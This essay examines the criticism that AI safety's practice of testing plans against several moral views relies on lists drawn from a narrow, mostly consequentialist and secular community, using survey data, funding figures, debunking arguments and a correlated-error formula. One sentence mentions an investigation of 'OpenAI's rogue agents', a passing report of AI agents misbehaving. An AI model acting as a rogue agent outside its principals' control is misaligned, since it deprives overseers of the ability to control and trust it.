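# The charge that AI safety weighs only its own community's moral views

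## What is being tested, and what the critics say is wrong with the test

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that tries to keep advanced AI systems from doing great harm, including causing human extinction. People in the field hold different theories of ethics, so they often defend a plan by arguing that it looks good under several rival moral views, and that nobody therefore has to settle which view is right before acting. Critics answer that one small community drew up the list of views, and that its members are mostly secular, mostly consequentialist (they hold that whether an act is right depends only on how good its outcomes are) and unusually concerned with how many people will ever live. If the critics are right, agreement among the listed views may show very little.

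### One grant under three moral views

Suppose a foundation is deciding whether to fund a research group to work on preventing an AI catastrophe, meaning here an event in which AI systems kill everyone alive. Suppose the grant would lower the chance of that event by one in a million, a figure invented only to make the comparison concrete.

The grant is very good under total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise the sum of well-being across everyone who will ever live. On this view, most of the loss from extinction is the lives of people not yet born. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) cites a low estimate of 10^16 future people (ten million billion) for a humanity that never leaves Earth. One millionth of that is ten billion lives, which count in the grant's favour as long as they would be worth living on the whole.

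On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people. Adding happy people is then not in itself a gain, so the 10^16 future lives no longer count. The roughly eight billion people alive today still do, and cutting their chance of all dying by one in a million saves 8,000 lives in expectation. The grant is therefore good on this view too, though by a margin more than a million times smaller. The reference entry *Ethics of existential risk* makes the general point that even if future people do not matter morally, an existential catastrophe (extinction, or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects) could be among the worst things imaginable, because it would cut short the life of everyone now alive.

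The rights-based view is harder to apply, because the main question under it is whether the grant wrongs anyone, and paying researchers does not seem to. If companies are exposing billions of people to a lethal risk without their consent, work that reduces the risk protects those people's rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* quotes a similar principle from Sven Ove Hansson, who holds that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only as part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. So the grant is probably good on this view too. Before approving it, though, a defender of rights would want to know whether the group's results would help a company release a dangerous system sooner, because then the grant might not be good.

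Someone who cannot decide among these three views is *morally uncertain*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reserves the term for doubt about basic moral principles, as distinct from doubt about facts that bear on morality. Whether the grant really lowers the risk by one in a million is a factual question, while whether people who may never exist have any claim on us is a moral one. A *credence* is the probability a person assigns to a moral view being right. The *sign* of a plan under a view is positive if the plan is good on that view and negative if it is bad. A *robustness test* checks whether the sign is positive under every view on the list, or nearly every view. The grant passes, with the caveat about rights.

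### Why people count signs

The obvious alternative is to average a plan's value over moral views, weighted by the credence in each. Philosophers call this average the plan's *expected choiceworthiness*, and several of them think we should maximise it. Averages reflect how much is at stake, which signs do not. This matters because a 49 per cent chance of committing an atrocity ought to worry us more than a 51 per cent chance of doing something slightly wrong.

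But averaging requires a common scale, and it is far from obvious that one exists. If a bystander can save five people by killing one, a utilitarian counts a net four deaths avoided, while a deontologist, who holds that some acts are wrong whatever their outcomes, sees a forbidden killing. There is no generally accepted way to determine which of these is the larger quantity.

Even with a scale for comparing moral theories, one theory can dominate the result. Someone might put 10 per cent credence in total utilitarianism and 90 per cent in the person-affecting view, and count a life as equally valuable on both. The grant's expected value would then be a billion lives from total utilitarianism and 7,200 from the person-affecting view, so nearly all of it would come from a theory this person thinks is probably wrong.

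A robustness test avoids both troubles by ignoring sizes. The price is that nearly everything now depends on which views are on the list.

The strict form of the test, which demands a positive sign under every view, resembles the position of the Jansenists, a party among Catholic theologians in the seventeenth century. They held that one should avoid any act with even a small probability of being wrong. Their Jesuit opponents would permit an act if the principle allowing it was at least as probable as the principle forbidding it. The strict standard is hard to follow because, with a long enough list of views, almost any plan, including doing nothing, is bad under at least one of them. "Nearly every view" is more usable, but it brings credence back into the test, because someone has to decide which dissenting views are too improbable to count.

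Some philosophers would reject the exercise entirely. Brian Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and Brian Hedden have each argued that what a person ought to do depends on the true moral principles and not on that person's doubts about them. If they are right, a better list would be no more useful as a guide than a worse one. Anyone who complains that a list is too narrow assumes that these philosophers are wrong, or at least that people who consult lists should consult good ones.

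Real lists are more elaborate than the three views above. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord discusses five moral foundations for reducing existential risk, which *Ethics of existential risk* lists as the future, the present, the past, civilisational virtues and cosmic significance. Rethink Priorities' *Moral Parliament Tool* is software for donors. Users choose the moral outlooks in which they have some credence, see how strongly each supports various charitable projects, and then pick a method for combining the results. The name comes from the *moral parliament*, a model in which each view gets delegates in proportion to one's credence in it and the delegates decide together.

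### The community behind the lists

Much of this work comes out of two overlapping networks. *Effective altruism* (EA), which took its name in 2011, is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find ways to do the most good. It also pays for malaria nets and campaigns for farm animals. The *rationalist community* grew up around the online forum LessWrong and related blogs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who created LessWrong, had earlier founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* traces modern research on making AI act in accordance with human values back to his work. Effective altruists supplied much of the early money. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a funder with close ties to the movement and is also Transformer's main funder, as the publication discloses. Transformer reported soon after the name change that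 Coefficient Giving had put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes the ideas of effective altruism, the study of existential risk and *longtermism* as foundational to the field. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority.

In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* (2022), Gebru described effective altruism as overwhelmingly white and male, and based mostly in Oxford and Silicon Valley. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* presents a paper Gebru wrote with Émile P. Torres; the acronym covers seven movements, including effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism. The philosopher Alice Crary criticised effective altruism's approach to charity in *Against 'Effective Altruism'* (2021). Cremer and Kemp criticise the dominant approach to studying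 existential risk, and *Whose Safety?* (2026) examines how rarely safety researchers write about race.

These different targets are easy to confuse when the criticisms appear side by side. An objection to how effective altruists choose charities may not apply to a laboratory's research on AI deception.

### The charge in four steps

Put together, the complaint about robustness runs roughly like this:

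1. The community that built AI safety is narrow.
2. Its make-up shapes which moral views its members take seriously.
3. Important views are therefore missing from their lists, or present in a distorted form.
4. Plans that they call robust are therefore not robust.

Each step can be wrong even if the others are right. For example, the community might be broader than it was. Transformer calls it small and homogeneous, but also quotes a researcher who says safety has become a very hot topic in computer science departments, and reports that applications to MATS, a training programme for new researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years. Still, more people don't necessarily bring more moral variety, and donors aligned with effective altruism help fund MATS.

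A narrow community might still take a wide range of moral views seriously, just as a philosopher can give a fair account of Kant without being a Kantian. The best numbers on insularity come from *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), which analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences. It found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed inside either AI safety or AI ethics, the neighbouring field that concentrates on present harms such as biased systems. This is strong evidence that the two groups seldom write papers together, but much weaker evidence about which moral views either group would put on a list.

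Judging a list by who wrote it is the step that can most easily mislead, because a homogeneous group may produce a good list and a very mixed committee may produce a poor one. A defender who shows that AI safety researchers are more varied than Gebru suggests hasn't shown that their lists are any good. A critic can show that a list is bad without using demographics, by reading it and looking for what is missing. The make-up of the community is a reason to check for omissions, and perhaps a guide to where to look.

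Last, a list of moral views can have a real gap without the verdict on the plan being wrong. Suppose the foundation left out a religious view on which human life is sacred. The grant is very likely good on that view as well, so including it would only add a fourth positive sign. To refute a strict claim of robustness, a critic needs one credible view on which the plan is bad. If the claim is only that the plan is good on "nearly every view", the dissenting view must also deserve enough credence to count. Critics can often show that the plan's robustness is unproven, because nobody has checked the missing views, before they can show that the plan is not robust. Much of the dispute comes from confusing these two conclusions.

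### Four ways a list can go wrong

"Missing or distorted" covers several different faults.

- Omission: a view is absent. The foundation's list of three has no religious view on it, and no view on which animals have rights.
- Miscoding: a view is present but misdescribed. Rethink Priorities represents a Kantian by numerical scores, while conceding that deontologists might care more about whether an act is permissible than about how much value it produces.
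- Skewed weights: a view has the wrong credence. In one exercise Rethink Priorities used a survey of effective altruists to fill its parliament, and utilitarians of various kinds got two thirds of the seats. As a model of the movement, which is how its makers offered it, that is fair enough; as a guide to what a reasonable person should believe, it would need a separate argument.
- Narrow question: the views are fine, but people consult them only about options that the community chose. *Whose Safety?* found that 8 of 2,182 safety papers mention race at all, 6 of them only in passing. If the plans up for testing all come from that literature, putting a theory of racial justice on the list will change little.

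Fixing one of these faults often does not fix another. Adding more views corrects an omission but not a miscoded view, which is easy to overlook because it is already on the list. Skewed weights cannot change a unanimous verdict, since if every view gives a positive sign, the result is positive whatever credence each view receives. The weights matter a great deal to anyone who averages across views or discounts a few dissenting ones as improbable.

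Even if the list were perfect, the question would still be narrow. The foundation asked whether the grant was better than keeping the money, not whether it was better than campaigning for a ban on the most dangerous systems or helping people already harmed by AI systems. The grant could be better than keeping the money on all three views and still be worse, on each of them, than an option nobody proposed.

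### Mistaken, or illegitimate

Critics also tend to conflate two complaints about the list as a whole. One is that it is likely to be mistaken, leading people to approve plans they should reject or to neglect better ones. The other is that it is illegitimate, because the plans affect everyone but almost no one had a say in choosing the values behind them. Cremer and Kemp make both complaints in one phrase when they call it "undemocratic and philosophically tenuous" to tie the study of humanity's survival to a niche belief system, though they grant that being unrepresentative does not make a view right or wrong.

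Whether a list of moral views is right and whether it was chosen fairly are separate questions. If five friends in Berkeley somehow wrote down every moral view worth considering, described each one accurately and gave each the credence it deserves, a farmer in Bangladesh could still object that nobody asked the people who will bear the risk. If a fairly chosen world assembly voted for a list that gives no weight to animal suffering, its procedure would be beyond reproach on most accounts of political legitimacy, but the list may still be badly wrong.

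The complaints are connected, because people who had no say may have known something that those who wrote the list did not, and then exclusion is one cause of error. But they call for different replies. "We checked your view and the plan still comes out well" is a good answer to someone who says the list is mistaken, but it doesn't answer someone who says that others had no right to do the checking on their behalf.

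## Who works on AI safety, and what they believe about morality

The charge starts from the claim that the community behind AI safety is narrow. Most of the data available to check this claim is about effective altruists. There are fewer surveys of AI safety researchers, and none seems to have counted how many are consequentialists.

### The EA Surveys

The EA Survey has run since 2014 and is open to anyone who identifies with effective altruism. The 2024 wave drew 2,078 respondents, of whom 68.8 per cent were men and 26.3 per cent women. Three quarters described themselves as White, and the median age was 31. Politically, 70 per cent leaned left, 4.5 per cent leaned right, and most of the others were centrist or libertarian. Nearly half were vegan or vegetarian, far more than in the general population, so the group does not routinely overlook animals.

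The proportion of men has barely changed since about 2018. Recent joiners include more women and fewer White people than earlier joiners. This could mean that recruitment has broadened, or that women join at the same rate as before but leave sooner than men.

The 2019 wave of the survey, for which Rethink Charity collected 2,513 valid responses, asked about moral theory. Of those who answered the question, 80.7 per cent identified with consequentialism, mostly in its utilitarian form. Men leaned towards it more than women did. About 86 per cent of respondents were atheist, agnostic or non-religious, up from 80 per cent the year before. Buddhists, at 5.4 per cent, were the largest religious group named in the write-up.

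Much of the argument about lists rests on the 80.7 per cent figure, which Rethink Priorities later drew on to allocate seats in a moral parliament. The figure is easy to overinterpret because respondents chose among four preset answers and decided for themselves what each one meant. The survey also shows only which theory most effective altruists favoured, not how seriously they took the others. Someone with 55 per cent credence in consequentialism would give the same answer as someone with 99 per cent, though the first has much more reason to consult other views.

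It is also seven years old, and no later wave seems to have published results on moral theory. The organisers kept the question about religion until 2022, with little change in the answers, and dropped it in 2024 to save space.

The closest thing to an update is a psychology study, *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2025), which compared 119 self-identified effective altruists with 65 people who had donated an organ to a stranger and 176 members of the public with similar demographics. It used a scale that splits utilitarian thinking into two parts. *Impartial beneficence* is the principle that one should do the most good for whoever needs it, near or far. *Instrumental harm* is a willingness to harm a few people to benefit many.

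The effective altruists scored highest on both impartial beneficence and instrumental harm. They also gave less weight than the other groups to reciprocity, deference to authority and family loyalty. The organ donors too scored above the public on impartial beneficence, but they did not endorse instrumental harm and they kept most conventional values. Caring about strangers as much as neighbours is therefore not unique to effective altruists or to people who reason as utilitarians do, though accepting harm to some for the sake of others is much closer to being so.

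There are reasons to be cautious about this finding. Law and colleagues recruited participants through the movement's forums and chat channels and through the Twitter account of the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer, whose followers presumably include many utilitarians. They discarded 87 of 206 completed surveys because of failed attention checks or duplicate addresses. They also warn that some effective altruists may endorse instrumental harm on a questionnaire to signal that they are consequentialists, without intending to act on it.

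### Philosophers and the public

The figure of 80.7 per cent is high compared with that for academic philosophers, who think about moral theories for a living. In the latest PhilPapers Survey, from 2020, David Bourget and David Chalmers gathered answers from 1,785 English-speaking philosophers. About 31 per cent accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, 32 per cent towards deontology and 37 per cent towards virtue ethics, which starts from good character instead of from rules or outcomes. Philosophers could endorse more than one theory, so the two surveys aren't exactly comparable, but differences in wording are unlikely to explain a gap of fifty points.

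On religion, effective altruists are far more secular than the public but not very different from philosophers. About 67 per cent of the philosophers accepted or leaned towards atheism, and 19 per cent towards theism. The Pew Research Center estimates that only about 24 per cent of the world's people had no religious affiliation in 2020, and that 29 per cent of American adults had none in 2023 and 2024.

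If a list were handed to experts to repair, a committee of academic philosophers would probably write a much less consequentialist one than a committee of effective altruists would, but it would be nearly as secular.

### Alignment researchers are not a sample of effective altruists

One survey has looked at the moral outlook of alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* describes 2024 responses from about 125 of them and about 250 effective altruists who did not do technical alignment work. Nearly all respondents found the survey through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum. AE Studio, a company that does alignment research itself, promised a $40 donation for each eligible respondent, and researchers were eligible only if a grant currently funded them. The sample therefore probably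 leans towards people whom existing funders like.

Men outnumbered women by almost 9 to 1 among the alignment researchers and by about 2 to 1 among the effective altruists. Only four of the researchers and two of the effective altruists called themselves conservatives. Eighty per cent of the effective altruists were progressive to some degree, compared with 55 per cent of the researchers.

AE Studio measured moral outlook with a questionnaire that scores people on traditionalism (authority, loyalty, established norms), compassion and liberty (which includes resistance to government control). Effective altruists and alignment researchers both scored low on traditionalism, but the effective altruists scored higher on compassion and the alignment researchers scored higher on liberty. Using the EA Survey to describe people in AI safety therefore makes alignment researchers look more left-wing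 and less male than they are.

The questionnaire does not measure how many alignment researchers are consequentialists. AE Studio links low traditionalism to a distance from rule-based ethics, but a person can care nothing for tradition and still think that individuals have rights nobody may override. The researchers' liberty scores suggest that some of them hold this view. The survey also included few women. If men outnumbered women 9 to 1, the sample would contain about a dozen women, and the finding that women in the field are keener on making it multidisciplinary depends on their answers.

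The results on longtermism surprised the people who collected them. About a quarter of the effective altruists agreed that longtermist causes should be the movement's primary focus, though as a group they had predicted that more than 40 per cent would. One critic objected that highly engaged members do favour such causes, and that those less keen on them are on the movement's fringe. Cameron Berg, replying for AE Studio, pointed out that nearly everyone in the sample was highly engaged, since the survey was for people who spent more than five hours a week on a cause.

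That answers the objection about engagement, but a bigger problem is that the sample excluded effective altruists who do technical alignment research, the very people one would expect to care most about the long-run future.

Pedersen and Moss (2025) report in *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* that respondents split into two camps on whether the very long-term future is the most important consideration in doing good, with an average close to neutral. Asked how to divide the effective altruism movement's resources, respondents gave about 35 per cent to longtermist causes, slightly more to helping people in the near term, and about 24 per cent to animals. Highly engaged members gave 38.9 per cent to longtermist causes. Even that figure may overstate their longtermism, because the category included global catastrophic risks, and someone who fears an AI disaster within ten years can want money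 spent on preventing it whatever they believe about distant generations.

Critics who assume that effective altruists share a belief in strong longtermism are therefore wrong about most of them, but may be less wrong about those in AI safety. Pedersen and Moss found that people who agreed with the longtermist statement, or who thought most of the future's value lies in the experiences of digital minds, also tended to rank AI risk higher.

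People in or close to the AI safety community also disagree openly about animals and suffering, including whose suffering the community overlooks. The research group Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML) polled EA Forum users on 15 statements and got 1,444 votes. Users were most divided on the claim that the AI safety community neglects non-human suffering. They leaned against the idea that work on *s-risks* (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale) is now more valuable than work on existential risk, while a panel of 14 researchers leaned in favour. As a commenter noted, the panel is a poor guide to the field because about five of its members work mainly on animal welfare or digital sentience.

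### A field that has outgrown its surveys

All these surveys reached people through the community's own websites and mailing lists. There is no register of effective altruists to draw a random sample from, and the EA Survey's organisers suspect that less engaged members are less likely to respond. The problem is worse for AI safety, because much of the field may never visit those websites.

In 2017 only a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI, according to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation within effective altruism. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field grew from about 400 full-time equivalents in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025, with about 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy.

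Its tables give a rough idea of where these people work. The entries for technical research add up to about 130 posts in university groups, 90 at four large AI developers (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta) and 50 at the British government's AI Security Institute. The largest policy entry is the European AI Office, also with 50. The count includes several organisations in China, as well as the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which come from a tradition concerned with accountability and present harms.

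These figures are guesses based on staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. One commenter noticed that each new estimate had revised the earlier years upwards, and inferred that the current one might be too low by 50 to 100 per cent. The figures leave out people who do safety research for only part of the week. The estimate's author also suspected, in *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, that academic numbers had grown faster than those in new effective altruist organisations. For 2026 there is little beyond the rough impression in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026) that everyone working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight.

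Someone can work on AI safety at the European AI Office or in a laboratory at Peking University without ever having read LessWrong. Nobody seems to have asked whether such people are consequentialists, are religious, or have any settled moral theory. This weakens the claim that the field as a whole is morally narrow, at least as a description of the present.

Engineers who join university groups to study how neural networks work add to the number of people in AI safety, but they do less to defend the field's lists of moral views for testing a plan, because they will probably never write one. Philosophers, grantmakers and researchers on priorities write those lists, and a large share of them come from effective altruism. The EA Surveys may therefore describe the people who write the lists reasonably well, even if they describe AI safety as a whole poorly.

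### How the community could pass on its morality

People who join the field from elsewhere might still absorb its founders' moral assumptions. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* gives the fullest account of how this could happen. It begins with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads a book about superintelligence, follows online debates about how to do the most good, and takes a job building language models to make them safer, all without being asked to adopt a moral theory.

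The paper describes four channels: online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. Moral assumptions could spread through these channels. A career adviser who ranks jobs by how much good they do assumes that good can be added up, and a student who follows the ranking accepts that assumption. A prize rewards the best answer to a question its sponsor chose. A forecast of the chance of extinction directs attention to extinction over other outcomes.

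Forums also control whose views are heard. To join the AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, a researcher must win "significant trust" from existing members, and Transformer reports that working on alignment professionally is not enough. One route the site suggests is posting good alignment work on LessWrong. Hiring can have the same effect. Alex Altair, who had recently been vetting applicants for a new research team, told Transformer that hiring someone you already know is much easier.

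Coefficient Giving spends at least ten times as much as almost every other funder of AI safety, according to *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026). The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another donor concerned with catastrophic risk, gave about $34 million across all causes in 2025, of which 86 per cent went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research, the non-profit that investigated the behaviour of OpenAI's rogue agents, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving.

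A dominant funder can shape a field's moral outlook without changing anyone's mind. It pays for projects that seem important given its own values, and researchers with other values work on something else or leave. It may also affect what people think their colleagues believe. AE Studio found that the causes with the most funding matched effective altruists' predictions of what the community would favour more closely than they matched its members' actual preferences. Effective altruists seem to have inferred the community's opinions from how its money was spent.

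*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* documents channels through which newcomers' moral views could change, but describing those channels does not measure what people believed before and after. In a related complaint, *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach*, written by an insider, warns that organisers who want more people working on AI risk have an incentive not to worry much about whether their arguments are solid. The concern is plausible and comes from someone well placed to raise it, but it does not show that organisers actually neglect the quality of their arguments.

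The best quantitative hint comes from the EA Survey. Pedersen and Moss found that engagement with effective altruism predicted people's priorities better than age, gender, ethnicity or student status did. Highly engaged members cared more about AI risk and animals, and less about climate change and global poverty. We can't tell from a single survey whether people take on the movement's priorities as they get more involved, or whether those who already share its priorities get involved while others drift off.

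The survey's organisers have tracked how the same people's political views changed over time. Of the 228 people they traced from 2022 to 2024 who initially placed themselves on the left, 61 had moved to the centre left. Nobody seems to have published the same analysis for moral theories.

Between 2022 and 2024, effective altruists gave AI risk increasing priority, while their agreement with the longtermist statement fell slightly, by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. This counts against a simple story of indoctrination, since we would expect both to rise if newcomers were adopting all of the founders' ethics. More likely, people grew more worried about AI because they had watched it improve, and kept whatever moral views they had.

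Members also spread their influence by taking jobs elsewhere. Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, and led its team investigating the beliefs behind its choice of causes. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced a move to the AI developer to help design the character of its model, Claude. One career is weak evidence about a field, but a person in that position may influence how a widely used AI system handles moral questions, and headcounts don't measure that influence.

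The concentration of funding may not last. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that Anthropic went public in November 2026 and that its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price. This is more than 500 times what Transformer reported Coefficient Giving had put into advanced AI since the start of 2024, though the promise covers charity of every kind and has no fixed timetable. Many employees will also have money to give, most of it locked up until spring 2027.

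More donors would leave researchers less dependent on one funder's judgement, but they might not bring different moral views. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, recalls a car journey with Dario Amodei, now its chief executive, when both were doctoral students. They discussed which charitable causes could do the most good, the question effective altruism starts from. Pollard reports that it is still uncertain what the new donors will support, and that charities working on global health and animal welfare already hope for a share of the money.

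## What a community's make-up can show about its moral views

Critics who point out that effective altruists are mostly secular, White and male usually mean this to count against the movement's moral views. Whether it does depends on the argument connecting who holds a view to a conclusion about the view.

### When the origin of a belief counts against it

The *genetic fallacy* is the mistake of judging a belief true or false by where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail. Daydreams are a poor source of chemistry, but he was right that benzene is a ring. Likewise, total utilitarianism might be right even if it appealed only to well-paid programmers in San Francisco.

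The origin of a belief can still affect how much support it has. Suppose Ana thinks it is 20 degrees outside because her thermometer reads 20, and then learns that the needle has been stuck there for a year. It may well be 20 degrees, but the thermometer would have read 20 in a heatwave or a frost, so the reading gives her no reason to believe it. Philosophers use the term *debunking argument* for reasoning that a belief loses support if its holders would have it whether or not it were true. Such an argument avoids the genetic fallacy because its conclusion is only that the belief lacks support, not that it is false.

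Suppose a community has an 80 per cent chance of endorsing some moral view if the view is right, and also an 80 per cent chance if it is wrong. Its endorsement is then no evidence for or against the view. If the second figure is 40 per cent, endorsement is twice as likely when the view is right, and someone who was 50 per cent confident in the view should become about 67 per cent confident on learning of the endorsement. To debunk the endorsement completely, a critic has to show that the two figures are equal. Showing that they are closer together than the community supposes would partly debunk it.

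The comparison is harder to make in ethics. We can easily imagine a frost instead of a mild day, but many philosophers think that basic moral principles could not have been different. If they are right, it is unclear what it means to suppose that a true principle is false. One way around this is to ask instead whether these people would have noticed if the arguments for the view had been bad.

So a critic has to show that people in AI safety hold their moral views because of their background or social circle, and that these influences would have led them to the same views however bad the arguments were. The large majority of consequentialists in the EA Survey establishes neither. Effective altruism invites people to do the most good they can, so consequentialists have an obvious reason to join. If they were consequentialists before they arrived, their beliefs explain the community's make-up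 and not the other way round. (Their agreement is then no evidence for consequentialism either, any more than a church full of Catholics is evidence for Catholicism.)

There is also some evidence that arguments change minds in this community. The EA Survey includes many vegetarians and vegans, few of whom can have adopted their diet just because they are affluent Westerners. However, social pressure alone can produce more vegetarians in a group that admires them.

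A community's make-up gives us more reason to distrust what its list of moral views omits than what it includes. If the person drawing up the list has never read any Confucian ethics, they would leave Confucianism out however plausible it was, so the omission is no evidence about its merits. The same person may have spent years on the objections to utilitarianism, so its place on the list reflects at least some scrutiny. Critics who say that a list is too short therefore have a stronger argument than those who attack consequentialism by describing consequentialists.

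### The critics come from somewhere too

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, write that critics in AI ethics tend to see alignment researchers as a cloistered group, mostly highly educated white men from fairly affluent, secular backgrounds, whose priorities are less impartial than they think. The paper presents this view as part of a stereotyped quarrel between two camps, and much of it is spent challenging the stereotypes. But it does find real moral differences. Alignment research mainly expresses utilitarian values, while AI ethics leans towards egalitarian or *prioritarian* ones, which give more weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Bristow and colleagues suggest that differences in background and privilege may partly explain this.

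Both AI safety and its critics have moral views with social origins, as every moral tradition does. Kant grew up among Pietists, members of a devout movement within Lutheranism. AI ethics grew partly out of critical theory and science and technology studies, which most people meet only in certain university departments. If a social origin were enough to debunk a belief, it would debunk every moral belief, including the belief that AI companies treat marginalised people unjustly.

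This reply answers the crude version of the argument but not the careful one, which depends on how well a group's beliefs respond to reasons, and groups can differ in that. People who would lose friends or grants by changing their minds are in a worse position to respond to reasons than people who would not. A moral claim that has persuaded people with little in common, some of them against their own interests, has been tested in a way that a claim popular in one circle has not. Critics can make comparisons like these, but they have to apply them to themselves as well. Roytburg and Miller's finding that most collaborations stay inside either AI safety or AI ethics is evidence that both fields are insular.

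### How much agreement among similar people is worth

Asking how much support people's agreement gives a belief is often more useful than asking whether the belief has any support, which is the usual subject of debunking arguments. Statistics has a formula for calculating how much support agreement provides.

Suppose *n* people each estimate the same quantity, and all are equally prone to error. Let *r* be the average correlation between two people's errors: 0 if one person's error tells us nothing about another's, and 1 if they always go wrong together. If the variance of a single person's error is σ², the variance of the error in their average is

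σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*.

For *m* completely independent people it would be σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*),

which is the number of independent opinions that the *n* correlated ones are worth. With 100 people and *r* = 0.3, this is 100/30.7, or about 3.3.

The number is so small because each person's error has a part that everyone shares, perhaps because they all read the same books, as well as a personal part. The correlation *r* is the shared part's fraction of the total variance. Averaging more people cancels out the personal parts but leaves the shared part unchanged. At *r* = 0.3, no number of people can be worth more than 1/0.3, or 3.33, independent opinions. A second hundred similar people would add about 0.04 of an opinion. Adding one newcomer to the first hundred, with errors unrelated to theirs, would add a whole opinion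 if the newcomer's view is given enough weight, but less than a tenth of one if all 101 views are simply averaged.

A consensus can be much less reliable when it reflects fewer independent judgments. If independent people are each right 60 per cent of the time on a yes-or-no question, the majority view among 101 of them will be right about 98 per cent of the time, but among three it will be right only about 65 per cent of the time. A community will be far too confident if it treats its consensus as the agreement of many independent people when it is closer to the agreement of a few.

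All this depends on *r*, and the figure of 0.3 is only an illustration. Nobody seems to have measured *r* for moral views in AI safety, and doing so would be hard because the formula concerns correlated *errors*, not agreement. Two good accountants who add up the same column will agree because both are right. We can separate shared error from shared insight in weather forecasts by waiting for the weather, but ethics has no agreed answers to check against.

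A survey of the members also wouldn't settle whether they share a moral error. The spread of opinion within a group reveals only the parts of people's errors that differ from person to person. The shared part moves everyone in the same direction, so members can't detect it by comparing their views. Effective altruists split into two camps on longtermism, which shows that they don't all think alike, but both camps could still share an error.

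The formula also treats a moral view as something like a number with an error around it, which works tolerably for a credence but less well for a whole moral outlook. Demographic similarity is also only a proxy for *r*. A man and a woman who learned their ethics from the same websites may have more correlated errors than two men who learned theirs in different places, one in a seminary and the other in a physics department. A community could therefore recruit for variety in gender or nationality and leave *r* roughly unchanged.

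The formula can't show which view is wrong, because the shared error could lie in any direction. It would discount a consensus among a hundred Kantians, or a hundred critics of effective altruism, by as much if their errors were equally correlated. The discount applies to the support a view gets from the number of people who hold it, not to the arguments for it. The loss may be small for a philosopher who has worked through those arguments, but a newcomer who defers to the clever people already in the field, as newcomers to most fields do, may lose most of the basis for their belief.

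### From eugenics to artificial general intelligence

Gebru and Torres make the best-known attempt to argue from a community's history to its present aims. In a 2024 paper, they contend that the seven TESCREAL ideologies drive many companies' efforts to build *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), an imagined system more intelligent than anything we have seen.

Torres describes the seven ideologies in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. Transhumanism, the central one, aims to use technology to turn humans into "posthumans" with powers such as immortality. Extropianism was the original name of the organised transhumanist movement in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Singularitarians expect technology, perhaps driven by self-improving AI, to advance faster than we can comprehend. Cosmists hope that humans will merge with machines and one day re-engineer space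 and time. The other three are rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Torres argues that the earlier ideologies gave rise to and shaped the later ones.

Gebru and Torres claim that transhumanism descends from eugenics, and that the other ideologies share this connection because of their close ties to transhumanism. They distinguish two waves of eugenics. The first began with Francis Galton's work after Darwin and tried to improve the "human stock" by controlling who had children. The second emerged in the 1990s, when genetic engineering seemed to make it possible to improve people within a single generation. According to Globaia's digest of the paper, Julian Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957. He was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962.

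According to the paper's abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprinted, the moral framework behind AGI has its roots in Anglo-American eugenics, and "as a result" racism, ableism and similar attitudes remain widespread in the movement to build it. Gebru and Torres concede that not everyone who wants to build AGI subscribes to the seven ideologies, but they maintain that the ideologies drive the race to build it. *Whose Safety?* builds on the paper's account of this history.

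The paper also argues that engineers test a system against its intended uses, so they cannot design proper tests for one that is supposed to do everything. This could be a good objection to building AGI even if transhumanists had no historical ties to eugenicists.

People who argue about TESCREAL tend to conflate three things that the ideologies might share: a history, a set of people, and a set of premises. Each requires different evidence and supports different conclusions.

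The historical link through Huxley is real, but it cannot support the conclusion on its own. Galton also introduced the statistical idea of correlation, so the *r* in the formula above descends more directly from eugenics than effective altruism does, and nobody thinks the formula is worse for it. A defender of Gebru and Torres could fairly reply that anyone can check a formula, whereas a moral idea is much harder to check independently of the culture it came from. That is a good reason to look for inherited attitudes, but it does not show that there are any.

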